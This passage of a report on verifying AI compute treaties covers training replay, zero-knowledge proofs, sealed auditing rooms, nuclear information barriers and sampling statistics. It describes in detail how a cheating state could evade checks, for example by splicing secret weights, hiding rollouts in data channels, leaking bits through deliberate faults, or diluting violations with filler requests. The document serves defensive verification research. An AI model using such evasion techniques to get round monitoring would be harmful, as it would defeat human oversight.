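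Using the rounding logs, the auditor reproduced training runs exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, which is strong evidence that the method works in principle. But the larger of the two models had only 117 million weights, about 1/850 as many as the example model. The auditor also repeated the entire run and saw all the data, whereas rival states would have to sample segments inside the auditing environment.

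### False starts and spliced weights

Suppose A secretly trains a model for three weeks and then declares the result to be the random starting weights of its official run. Replaying the official run would not reveal the earlier training, because every segment would replay correctly. Jia and colleagues test for this by comparing the starting weights with the random distribution they supposedly came from. After fewer than ten training updates, the weights deviated from that distribution by an amount that truly random weights would match less than 1% of the time. The two states could also generate the starting weights from a seed to which both contribute, so that A cannot choose them.

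Many runs start from an existing model, so the verifier has to trace that model back to its origin too. Models trained before the agreement have no such training record, so the parties would have to declare and commit to them when the agreement takes effect. Cankaya's sample rules also require developers to file commitments with at least one independent body, covering all later checkpoints and the training data used between them.

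A can also splice in outside work partway through a run. Suppose the weights at step 412,300 come from the official run and those at step 412,400 come from a secret one. Only one of the 10,000 segments is then false, so B has a 1% chance of finding it by replaying 100 segments at random. This makes training harder to check by sampling than inference, where a large amount of forbidden work normally leaves many false records.

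However, a splice usually changes the weights much more than ordinary training does. Jia and colleagues therefore replay the segments with the largest changes, a method they introduced to save computation. A could make the jump less noticeable by spreading it over 1,000 segments, but 100 random replays would then almost certainly find at least one of them. A verifier should therefore replay both the segments with the largest changes and a random sample of the others.

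Replay also can't show that the training data is harmless. The recorded steps could be genuine while the data came from a forbidden model, which would pass some of its abilities on to the new one. Baker and colleagues list tests for code and data designed to fool partial replay as an open research problem. Replay can't detect a second run that A never recorded, so B also needs the chip-time accounting and physical sensors described earlier.

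### Sampled proofs of pre-training

A might also hide other uses of its chips by fabricating a consistent record of training that its cluster never did. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), guard against this by tapping the links between servers. The declared training must reproduce the gradients and other data that the taps fingerprinted while the cluster was running.

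Their design covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It replaces the auditing environment with zero-knowledge proofs, which let A prove that it followed the committed procedure without revealing the weights or the model's design to B. At every step, A's chips also hash six sets of internal values for each layer of the model. When B challenges a step, A repeats it on its own chips and feeds the internal values into the proof program. The program checks these values against the hashes, then checks only a random selection of the arithmetic that connects them, because repeating the whole step in the program would take far too much computation.

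Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, not counting the proofs. Most of this comes from making training deterministic. The figure is based on a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips, whereas the run they consider uses 405 billion weights and 16,384 chips. They also report that, for tensor parallelism, the available deterministic settings would reduce the bandwidth between the chips that share a multiplication by 64% to 89%, so this step needs new software.

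The storage estimate is also tight, because its 81 terabytes can hold only the weights from the last 100 steps. In a run of a million steps, 100 steps take about ten minutes, so B would have to issue its challenge within that time. To let B challenge older steps, A must either keep far more data or regenerate the weights exactly from earlier checkpoints.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, and list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs that span several data centers, so it leaves out much of how companies build their leading models.

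### Showing that a data center is not training

If an agreement bans training altogether, the verifier only needs to know that no training took place. One way to enforce the ban is to slow down the exchange of gradients. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its verification plan would slow the exchange by removing the fast network between racks of servers and limiting how much data each rack can send over the remaining network.

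A bandwidth limit on its own looks like a weak defense, because a training run can compress its updates and send them less often. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for compressed text, sending the example model's 200 gigabytes of gradients would take five and a half hours instead of a few seconds. But the developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed their updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. With the same technique, the example run would take only four or five times as long as normal. The Covenant-72B run used about 20 copies of the model, and it is unclear how well the technique works with the much larger number in a frontier run.

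*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a stricter test. A workload is compartmentalized if it splits into many separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of processing. The prover first commits to a fixed set of files, including the model and the program that runs it. The verifier then picks recorded outputs at random, and the prover must reproduce each one from those files and the corresponding small input.

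Inference passes easily, since a prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes and the example model needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to process it. The training run takes 10²⁵ operations, 50 million times as many. A cheater could cut the run into pieces small enough to meet the processing limit, but each piece has to start from the current training state. That state isn't in the fixed files, so it counts as input, and at 1.2 terabytes it is about half a million times too large. Even an update compressed as much as Covenant-72B's would be over 1,000 times too large.

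The paper argues that no frontier training run could pass the test, even with algorithms designed to evade it, and the size of the gap makes this plausible. The verifier only has to check sizes, processing and matching hashes, so it doesn't need to see the program or the weights. Services that take in or produce video might need looser limits, which would narrow the gap. Small adjustments to an existing model could fit within the limits, so an agreement that bans all fine-tuning would still need a check against the approved-model list.

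### Reinforcement learning as a test case

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) points out that the effects of growing inference compute depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train models inside the lab.

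For example, a round with 1,000 problems, 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt produces 640 million tokens. If A trains on only the most useful tenth of the attempts, generating the rollouts takes 77% of the operations in the round. A treaty that limits training compute but counts only the training steps would therefore miss about three-quarters of the operations.

A could try to evade a ban on training by producing the rollouts at a monitored site with an approved model and doing the training steps on a small number of hidden chips. Replay and compartmentalization checks would pass because the inference at the monitored site is genuine. Reinforcement learning works best when the rollouts come from the latest version of the model, but once A loads the updated weights onto the monitored servers, a check against the approved-model list can expose them. A could still use an approved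 model's best answers to train a different model elsewhere. To catch that, B would have to find the hidden chips or notice unusual requests, such as thousands of attempts at the same exam questions.

Rollouts are also small enough to smuggle out. The text of this round takes up 1.4 gigabytes. If replay left 2% of tokens as ties, the data center in the earlier table could hide 5.4 gigabytes a day, enough for almost four such rounds. Covert rollouts are one reason *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets the acceptable hidden capacity at 0.01%, or about half a gigabyte a day in this data center.

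If the agreement permits reinforcement learning within limits, B has to check the whole cycle, so a segment would have to include the rollouts, the scores and the training step. The manifest must also state which version of the weights produced each rollout, since large systems often keep generating rollouts while the weights change. When the model uses a web browser or runs programs during a rollout, A has to record the responses and outputs, because a website may look different a month later. Exact replay could in principle check all of these steps, but it requires a much longer record for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

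### Should inference come first?

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into training verification now. AI 2040 recommends verifying inference first and allowing training only once it can be verified. Cankaya also prefers to start with inference, but suggests relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

The case for this order is that inference verification seems closer to working than training verification, and it would let data centers shut down by a pause in training reopen for approved models. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, expects that pausing training today, without such tools, would probably mean shutting data centers down. States can check a shutdown fairly easily, because operators can't hide a large data center's demand for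 power and cooling. But as *Notes on software based compute usage verification* (2025) points out, a shutdown also prevents anyone from using the chips for anything else, including AI assistants that people value.

It isn't necessarily quick, however. The memory wipes that could back it up are still immature. An early attempt on a single rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training algorithms that get around strong inference checks, unless AI is rapidly speeding up the research. That exception matters because governments are most likely to want a pause when AI research is accelerating.

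Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only checks. These checks support a general pause, whereas training verification would let some training continue under agreed limits. Lui still thinks inference-only checks are of some use, and she doesn't advocate rushing into training verification, which she considers arguably more demanding.

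The choice therefore depends on what governments are willing to sign:

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|
| No new training | Everything the servers send out is inference from approved models |
| Training below an agreed size | Each declared run is genuine from its starting point onward, and there are no others |
| A limit on the share of computing used for AI research | What all the chips are doing, including small experiments and rollouts |
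| No training on certain kinds of data | What the data contains, in addition to the checks on the run |

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes starting with rules of the third kind. Companies would regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs such accounting, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitored. Such reporting could begin between companies and auditors who trust each other to some degree. Between rival states, auditors would need something like replay to confirm that work labeled as serving customers wasn't a batch of rollouts.

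Verifying inference first makes sense as an engineering plan, since training checks need the same hashes, challenges and auditing environment. But Lui's warning still applies to the parts of training verification that inference work won't produce, such as taps for the links between servers, deterministic gradient sums and trustworthy starting points. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that even a proof of concept for pre-training takes three years. If they are right, a government that doesn't fund these parts until inference verification succeeds would have to maintain the pause for at least three more years or let training resume unchecked.

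## The auditing environment: examining secret data without releasing it

To replay a workload, somebody has to load the model's weights, the users' text and the replay metadata into a computer. The prover won't load them into the verifier's computer if that computer could pass them on, and the verifier won't trust a result from the prover's computer. Cankaya proposes putting both computers in a sealed room, giving them the same data, and letting a message out only if both computers agree on it.

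### Three clusters in one room

The room is inside the prover's data center, so the secret data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters use different hardware, software and suppliers. Air gaps cut them off from all other networks, and only a few optical fibers cross the boundary. Cankaya thinks the equipment could fit into three server racks, because it examines only a small sample of the records and no customers are waiting for answers.

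State B can accept a clean verdict because its own cluster must also have reached it. State A can tolerate B's cluster in its building because that cluster can't send anything out unless A's cluster has produced exactly the same message. Two clusters would be enough for both guarantees. A third identifies the outlier when the other two disagree, and an attacker has to defeat it as well.

### One audit, step by step

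Suppose B's random selection has landed on the request to summarize a contract. The audit then runs as follows:

1. B sends the hashes of the chosen blocks into the room over a one-way link.
2. A sends in the original traffic, the manifest entries and the replay metadata. A fiber splitter gives every cluster an identical copy.
3. Each cluster puts the packets back together into a prompt and an answer. It checks the traffic against the challenged hashes and the contents against the manifest.
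4. Each cluster reruns the model under the conditions in the metadata and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
5. Each cluster screens the workload: whether it was inference or training, whether the model is on the approved list, and whether the use was allowed.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If all of them match, the message leaves through a device that regenerates the signal, and a splitter sends it to both A and B.

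After a violation, the message can list the hashes of the suspicious blocks. Its format has to be rigid, because any choice of wording or order could carry a secret.

An audit can also stop early for the three reasons given earlier. A broken disk doesn't excuse A from producing traffic that matches the hashes, because A could otherwise lose any record it didn't want to show. If the replay gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate, because A may have lied or something may have broken.

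If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation. This rule helps a cheater, because A can program its own cluster to report "no violation" whatever it finds. A clear violation then produces only a disagreement, which looks the same from outside as a broken machine. The states could agree that two matching verdicts out of three are enough to report a violation, but then A would have to trust the third party not to join B in inventing one. Cankaya treats the investigation as partly a political question and leaves it out of the draft.

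### Splitters, one-way links and regenerated signals

A and B both have to trust the parts that connect the clusters, so Cankaya restricts them to simple optical ones.

A **passive splitter** lets each side see exactly what the other side sends or receives. The simplest kind is two glass fibers fused together so that light from one passes into both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope. If a thorough inspection would destroy the splitter, the parties can make it easy to replace, so that they can send the old one to a laboratory at short notice.

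A **data diode** is a link that carries signals in only one direction. Without it, B's cluster could send secrets back along the fiber that brings in the challenges. The sending device has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving device has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light traveling backward. A can also put splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for backward light, since even a single flash would be evidence of tampering.

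**Regenerated output** guards against secrets hidden in the physical signal. B's cluster could send the correct verdict but encode extra bits in the exact timing of the pulses or in tiny changes of wavelength. A's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it with A's own laser, in batches or at random moments. As in the gateway, a splitter returns a copy to B's cluster so that B can check that A forwarded the message unchanged.

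A could also block messages farther along the route to B. B would notice if an expected reply never came. Cankaya suggests that the taps, which send a steady stream of hashes, sign a running summary of everything they have sent, which would reveal gaps.

### A simple instructor and a fast executor

Rerunning a large model in reasonable time requires fast hardware, and fast hardware, even a state's own chips, is too complex for anyone to be sure it has no flaws. Cankaya therefore divides each party's cluster into an instructor and an executor.

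The instructor is a small device, possibly a custom FPGA, that handles only simple, security-critical jobs. It compares bits, reads file headers, manages memory and checks that both parties have signed a program before it runs. Its design can be small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. The executor can be an ordinary AI server. It does the heavy computing, but its owner doesn't have to trust it.

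A's hackers might have secretly taken control of B's executor. If the executor knew the claimed answer, it could return that answer without running the model, and a false record would pass. So the instructor sends the executor the inputs but not the claimed answer, then compares the executor's result with A's claim. To match an answer of several hundred tokens without knowing it, the executor has to run the computation.

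This protection has a weakness because A supplies the inputs. If A controls the executor, it might also be able to hide the claimed answer in them. B can reduce this risk by repeating some audits on different chips, or on ordinary processors with an emulator. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead of emulating AI chips at around 10,000 times, far above Cankaya's minimum of ten times. Cankaya's figure is probably lower because it is for an emulator that only has to imitate the chips' rounding. Baker and colleagues also suggest that B could surround A's type of AI chip with processors and network equipment from B's own suppliers, which would give a compromised chip fewer ways to cause harm.

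The instructor also can't hide the answer in the fast approximate checks described earlier, because the executor has to feed the recorded text to the model. A compromised executor could then report that every recorded token scored well. To prevent this, the instructor has to withhold something else that the executor must reproduce, such as recorded internal values, or have the executor generate the text from scratch. Generating the text from scratch loses the fast check's three- to fivefold speed advantage.

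### What a deliberate fault can leak

The verifier might accept a hidden channel of a few kilobits a second at the prover's servers if that is too slow to make secret work useful. The auditing environment needs a much stricter standard, because it contains programmable machines that B controls and that can search A's weights, training data and customer conversations. Cankaya warns that leaking fewer than ten bits could be consequential. A single bit can reveal, for example, whether any audited conversation mentions a particular military operation. But the auditing environment takes up only a few racks, which are much easier to guard and shield than a whole data center.

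Comparing outputs leaves one channel for leaking secret data. B could program its cluster to disagree with the others if the answer to a question about the data is yes. Only the fact that the clusters disagreed leaves the room, but B can infer the answer from it. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes a related attack on smart cards and similar devices. The attacker causes a temporary fault and sees whether the device still gives a correct answer. This can reveal bits of a secret key even if the device checks every result before releasing it.

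Cankaya counts one leaked bit per deliberate fault and wants the parties to agree on a budget for faults, beyond which they become suspicious. Under a budget of 52 faults a year, that would mean 52 bits a year. But B can learn more than this if it sees which audit failed. With 1,000 audits a day, there are 365,000 a year, and choosing one of them for a fault conveys about 18 bits. For up to k faults among n reports, the maximum is roughly log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reports out of n, as long as k is small compared with n. It therefore depends on how often the room reports:

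| When the room reports faults | Up to 12 faults a year | Up to 52 faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| After every audit | 193 bits | 735 bits |
| Once a day, as "none" or "at least one" | 73 bits | 212 bits |
| Once a week, as "none" or "at least one" | 38 bits | 52 bits |

A strong encryption key has 256 bits, so 735 bits could hold two. Weekly reports would prevent this with little inconvenience to B, since the workloads it audits may already be weeks old. The room would also have to hold back clean verdicts until the end of the week, because otherwise a missing verdict would show which audit had failed.

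A small budget also requires reliable equipment. Fifty-two faults in 365,000 audits is about one in 7,000, and accidental errors count toward that total. Repeating a failed audit inside the room would remove most random errors, such as a flipped memory bit, before they were reported outside, but it wouldn't stop a machine that its owner had programmed to fail every time. Cankaya's list of open questions includes how much leakage from faults and retries, if any, is acceptable.

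The budget also has to account for A, who can use disagreements to hide violations. If B's audits examined ten real violations a year, A's cluster could block all ten verdicts and still use less than a fifth of a 52-fault budget. The parties therefore need to follow up every disagreement that persists, even when the total is within the budget.

### Nuclear information barriers

Arms control specialists have worked on a smaller version of this problem since the early 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead of the declared type. The warhead's radiation can show this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier takes the measurement and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

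Brookhaven National Laboratory developed CIVET, an early system for examining secret data without releasing it. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a radiation detector that fed data to a single custom circuit board with no operating system. Four removable memory cards held all the system's software and data. One card held the program. The inspecting side supplied another, which held a check code for every word of the program, and the machine stopped if a word didn't match its code.

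*Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that CIVET examined warheads and warhead components in US government exercises and demonstrations. By 2001, a Russian team was studying its strengths and weaknesses. Vanier and colleagues' paper describes precautions that reflect the distrust involved. Everyone entering the measurement area would wear special clothing and pass through a metal detector, and a security officer would check their glasses and hearing aids. Technicians would check for hidden batteries by measuring the voltage in the circuits with the power off.

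Sandia National Laboratories took a different approach with TRIS, which Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) describe in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*. A steel plate separates its two processors. The "red" one handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one handles the keypad and display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once the secret measurement begins, only code numbers for prepared messages can pass between them. A 12-volt battery powers the device, and a filter cleans the current before it reaches the red side.

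The red processor reduces the radiation measurement to 17 numbers and compares them with a stored template for that type of warhead. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), Glaser, Barak and colleagues give the count as 16 and find it remarkable that so few numbers are enough.

The inspected country had to supply the TRIS equipment, because protecting its secrets took priority. This made it harder to convince the inspectors that nobody had rigged the device. To check the device, the inspectors could enter a key of their choice, have TRIS compute a hash of its software with that key, and compare the hash with one from an identical device known to be genuine. They could also scan the welds of the steel case, because the random crystal patterns in the welds uniquely identify the case.

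In 1997, a predecessor of TRIS worked in demonstrations at Los Alamos and at Pantex, the US warhead assembly plant. The designers later found gaps in TRIS itself. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the instrument that sorted the radiation signals sat outside the protected case, and one logic chip contained data that the software check didn't cover. Sandia completed the second version in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a third, which keeps the division into a red and a black side.

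This history supports the output half of Cankaya's design by showing that engineers can build a device that examines a secret and releases only a yes or a no. However, the reported uses were exercises and demonstrations, and the task was easy. TRIS runs one fixed program on 17 numbers, and it still needed two redesigns. The auditing environment has to take in terabytes of weights and run new programs whenever the rules change. Its main advantage over TRIS is that inspectors bring their own machine instead of having to accept one supplied by the inspected country.

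### TrustGuard

Computer security has a closer match for the idea that a small device can control a powerful one. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) presents TrustGuard, a system based on the observation that checking a computation can be much simpler than performing it. A device called the Sentry sits between an untrusted computer and all its connections to the outside. The computer sends the Sentry a continuous record of what the program does. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic, checks cryptographically that nobody has altered the memory contents, and lets output through only if it results from running approved software correctly.

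The Sentry can leave out most of the circuitry that makes a modern processor fast and complicated. Its design takes 3,543 lines of code, compared with 7,270 to 22,827 for four complete processors. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype on an FPGA. In separate simulations of the whole system, the checks slowed the main processor by about 15% on average and increased energy use by 41%.

TrustGuard protects only a single processor core. Giving each core of a larger processor its own Sentry would require more bandwidth than Zhang and colleagues consider feasible, and an AI chip does thousands of operations in parallel. Cankaya's instructor avoids the bandwidth problem by checking only the executor's final result, but each party then has to repeat the whole computation. TrustGuard also doesn't address hidden signals in energy use or timing, or information that leaks through failures, so it can't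 solve the problem of deliberate faults. And it relies on one Sentry that everyone trusts, which rival states don't have.

### Simpler arrangements

Three clusters per room are expensive, and other designs make do with less:

| Arrangement | Who supplies the computers | Why the prover expects no leak | Why the verifier believes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party room | Prover, verifier and third party | Its own cluster must agree to every output | Its own cluster must agree to every verdict |
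| Two-party room | Prover and verifier | Same | Same |
| Trusted cluster | Verifier | It controls the building and all communication | It owns and runs all the equipment |
| Confidential computing | The maker of the prover's chips | The chip encrypts data and runs only agreed programs | The chip signs the result |

In the two-party version, a third party's computer or a team of inspectors steps in only after a failed audit, so the third party sees far less secret data. In the meantime, however, A and B have no independent evidence about which machine is wrong, and a cheater can use the delay.

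Baker and colleagues proposed the trusted cluster, which they envision at a site outside the prover's data center. The verifier provides, guards and operates the chips. The prover controls the outer room, where it can block radio waves with a metal enclosure, search people as they leave, and limit how much data goes out. A bribed guard could defeat these measures, but Baker and colleagues point out that companies already face that risk in their own data centers.

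If the prover limits only the amount of output, the verifier can still use the permitted bits to carry out secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that a prover who knows which tests the verifier will run could predict some of the results and check that the output contains nothing unexpected. Doing this for every audit would require a second cluster to compute the predictions, an arrangement close to the two-party room.

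Confidential computing would be the easiest to install because it needs no separate room or computers, but it requires trusting the chip's maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, adds that it protects poorly against skilled physical attacks and that current versions are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related security features. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An insecure auditing cluster would be much cheaper to replace, which is a good reason to keep the checking hardware separate from the hardware it checks.

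### One room per site or a shared one

Every additional auditing environment is another room from which A's secrets might leak to B. If each room had a 0.1% chance of leaking each year, the annual chance of at least one leak among 100 independent rooms would be 9.5%. A single shared room would keep the risk at 0.1%, but a leak there could expose the secrets of every company that used it. The data would also have to travel to the room, as it would to the shared data center that Harack and colleagues propose. The standard design in Cankaya's draft has a room at each site, but the draft leaves open whether a few shared rooms would be safer and what transfer procedure the authorities would accept.

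A large company might compromise by building one room to serve several of its sites. It would then send weights only between its own buildings and have fewer rooms to guard.

### Installation and power

Someone has to bring B's computers into A's building and connect them to A's, but Cankaya has no procedure for this yet. A will want to search the machines for transmitters, while B will worry that A's technicians might alter them. Vanier and colleagues describe one remedy from arms control, which is to pick the part to install at random from a large batch of similar ones and take apart others from the batch. To have a good chance of getting a rigged part installed, B would have to rig much of the batch, and A would then probably find a rigged part among those taken apart. But this method can miss flaws as subtle as the altered doping described earlier. It would also let A study the machines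 meant to catch it cheating and rehearse attacks on copies of them.

A splitter on the cables that bring in data makes sure that all clusters receive the same signal. Cankaya doesn't say whose device should send that signal or how the parties would secure that device.

Power cables could also be a hidden channel, and A could try to cause errors in B's cluster by disturbing the power supply. TRIS largely avoided these problems by running on a battery. A rack of leading AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so three racks would need a large power supply with filters that both sides accept. Cankaya also lists this as an open problem.

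### Shared flaws in separate machines

The arrangement depends on the clusters not failing in the same way. An attacker who already controls one cluster has to defeat the other two. If each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.01%. If there is also a 0.1% chance of such a flaw in something they share, such as a piece of software, the total rises to about 0.11%, which is eleven times as high.

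It will be difficult to build clusters that have nothing in common. Only a few factories make advanced chips. All clusters have to read the same file formats, run the same model and produce identical verdicts, which encourages the parties to share code. The clusters also receive the same data from A, so one malicious file could exploit a common flaw in all of them at once.

Aircraft, trains and spacecraft already use redundant computers that compare results, but Cankaya notes that they are usually meant to catch accidental faults. Random hardware faults rarely affect two machines in the same way at the same moment, whereas an attacker looks for a flaw that the machines share. SAFER PATH, an earlier security design that Cankaya cites, spreads programs across many untrusted processors and was meant to use different kinds of processor. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it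 didn't test whether diversity works. In a useful early experiment, separate teams would build two or three small clusters from different parts, and attackers would then look for a single input that defeats them all.

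## How many workloads to sample

An auditing environment that fits into three racks can repeat only a tiny part of what a large data center computes. Cankaya accepts this limit because a covert adversary must avoid being caught even once, so the verifier only has to catch one violation. The chance of catching one depends on how many workloads the verifier checks and how many break the rules.

Suppose a share p of state A's recorded workloads breaks the rules, and state B picks one workload at random. The chance that B picks a compliant one is 1 − p. If B picks n workloads independently, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore:

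1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of workloads break the rules and B checks 100, the chance that it finds nothing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so it has a 63.4% chance of catching at least one violation. This calculation covers only recorded work and assumes for now that a check never misses a violation.

B can also use the formula to work out how large p could still be after n clean checks. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is approximately e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A clean audit therefore rules out a violating share above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. If the share had been higher, B would have found a violation at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that A is honest, because that probability also depends on what B had reason to believe before the audit.

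| Checks | A clean audit rules out a violating share above | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | Practically 100% | 99.995% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of requests, because each random pick has the same chance p of hitting a violation whether A's chips handled a hundred thousand requests or many billions. If 0.1% of requests break the rules, 3,000 checks have a 95.3% chance of catching at least one violation among 100,000 requests and a 95.0% chance among 17 billion. The chances differ slightly because B never picks the same request twice, which matters only when the sample is a noticeable share of all requests.

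Cankaya concludes that sampling becomes useful once the verifier can run hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. That is right for large violations, such as the uses of thousands of chips over several months that Baker and colleagues want to detect. If A misused 2,000 of its 200,000 chips and recorded the work under a false label, about 1% of its chip time would be in violation, and 300 checks spread evenly over all of A's chip time would have a 95% chance of catching it.

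### A tiny share of 17 billion requests

Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 1.7 × 10¹⁰ requests a day, or about one request per GPU per second. B makes about 11,000 checks a day, which is the number of cryptographic proofs that 100 GPUs could produce. If no check fails that day, B can rule out violations in more than 0.028% of requests.

Even 0.028% of 17 billion requests a day is nearly 5 million. How much that matters depends on the rule. In chip time, it equals 56 GPUs running around the clock, which is negligible next to the 10,000 chips that train a large model for a month in the earlier example. But if the rule forbids fraud or covert influence campaigns, 5 million requests a day could support a very large operation.

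Now suppose only 1,000 requests a day break the rules, taking up about 17 minutes of a single GPU's time. B's 11,000 checks have about a 0.065% chance of catching one of them. For a 95% chance of catching one on the same day, B would have to sample about 0.3% of all requests, which is 51 million checks, more than 4,600 times as many.

So the number of checks stays the same when the fleet grows only if B cares about the share of violations. If a fixed number of violations would do serious harm, the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the fleet. The required sampling rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of violations:

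| Violations | Sampling rate for a 95% chance of catching one | Checks among 1.7 × 10¹⁰ requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 51 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 510,000 |
| 5 million | 0.00006% | 10,000 |

In the same paper, Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. One million checks would reliably catch A if it committed about 51,000 violations a day, but no realistic amount of random sampling would do so if it committed only ten.

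### Missed violations and repeated days

Checks sometimes miss violations. If a check detects only a share s of the violations it examines (its sensitivity), p in the formula becomes p × s. A screening program that detects half of all fraudulent conversations therefore needs twice as many checks to get the same result.

Sensitivity differs between violations. Replay detects a completely different model almost every time, but judging a conversation's purpose is much harder. For some violations the sensitivity is close to zero, so more sampling is useless. For example, the average token score described earlier could not detect a small change in temperature on mixed hardware, even with 10,000 tokens per batch. The two states can estimate sensitivity by planting known violations in the audits, but A will withhold its best methods of disguise from that test.

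Repeated audits raise B's chance of catching violations. If B makes n checks a day for d days and the violations continue at the same rate, n × d replaces n in the formula. With 11,000 checks a day, the chance of catching someone who commits 1,000 violations a day reaches 21% after a year and 95% after almost 13 years. At a sampling rate of 0.01%, or 1.7 million checks a day, it reaches 95% after 30 days.

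If B samples workloads at a constant rate r, A's risk of discovery reaches 95% after about 3/r violations, however A spreads them over time. At a rate of 0.01%, that is 30,000 violations. B can choose its rate by deciding how many violations it could tolerate before it finds out.

Suppose A uses an updated model that isn't on the approved list to produce one round of reinforcement learning a day, with 64,000 attempts at problems per round, as in the section on training. B's 11,000 checks have a 4% chance of picking at least one of these attempts on any given day. The chance that B has picked at least one so far passes 50% on day 17 and reaches 98% after 100 days. That would be good enough against a project that takes a year, but not one that takes a week.

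If B becomes suspicious in June, it can also go back and sample a day in March much more heavily, provided A still has to keep that day's plaintext.

### Violations that sit together

The arrangement of the violations affects B's chance of catching one if B picks groups of requests, but not if it picks single requests at random. B has a reason to pick whole batches when replay is exact, because the auditing environment has to run a batch of the original size to repeat even one request on the original type of GPU. If that size is 40, B can check all 40 original requests in about the time it takes to run the challenged request with 39 dummies.

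But 11,000 checked requests then come from only 275 batches. A's software decides which requests share a batch, so B has to assume that A's violations fill whole batches. If they do, a clean audit only rules out a violating share above 3/275, or 1.1%. A could then have up to 185 million violating requests a day, instead of nearly 5 million, and still pass. B can still check whole batches, since the extra requests add little work, but it should enter the number of batches in the formula, not the number of requests.

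The same problem arises with buildings and pods. The fleet might have 400 pods of 500 chips each. If B thoroughly inspects ten random pods a day, A can keep all its violations in one pod and face a 2.5% daily risk of discovery. B would need about four months to have a 95% chance of finding them. If B spread the same number of checks over all 400 pods, A would gain nothing by concentrating its violations.

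### Counting requests or chip time

A can also exploit the choice of sampling unit. If B samples requests, A can halve the violating share by adding 17 billion harmless requests of a few words each, which takes little chip time. A can also pack forbidden work into fewer, longer requests. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation.

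Sampling by GPU-hours makes it harder for A to dilute its violations with short filler requests. B picks a random moment on a random chip and checks the workload that was running, so a workload that took five times as long is five times as likely to be picked. A would have to use real chip time on filler to dilute its violations.

Sampling by GPU-hours also raises the daily chance of catching one of the attempts in the reinforcement-learning example, from 4% to 18%. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as in earlier examples, the average request in Cankaya's fleet is about 2,000 tokens long. The attempts are 10,000 tokens long, so each takes up about five times as much chip time as an average request. The sampled workloads are also longer on average, so each check takes more compute.

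Measuring in chip time also makes results comparable between models. Cankaya calculates that the same fleet would answer about 1.7 × 10⁸ requests a day if its model were 100 times as large. The 0.028% limit would then correspond to about 47,000 requests instead of nearly 5 million, but it would still equal 56 GPUs.

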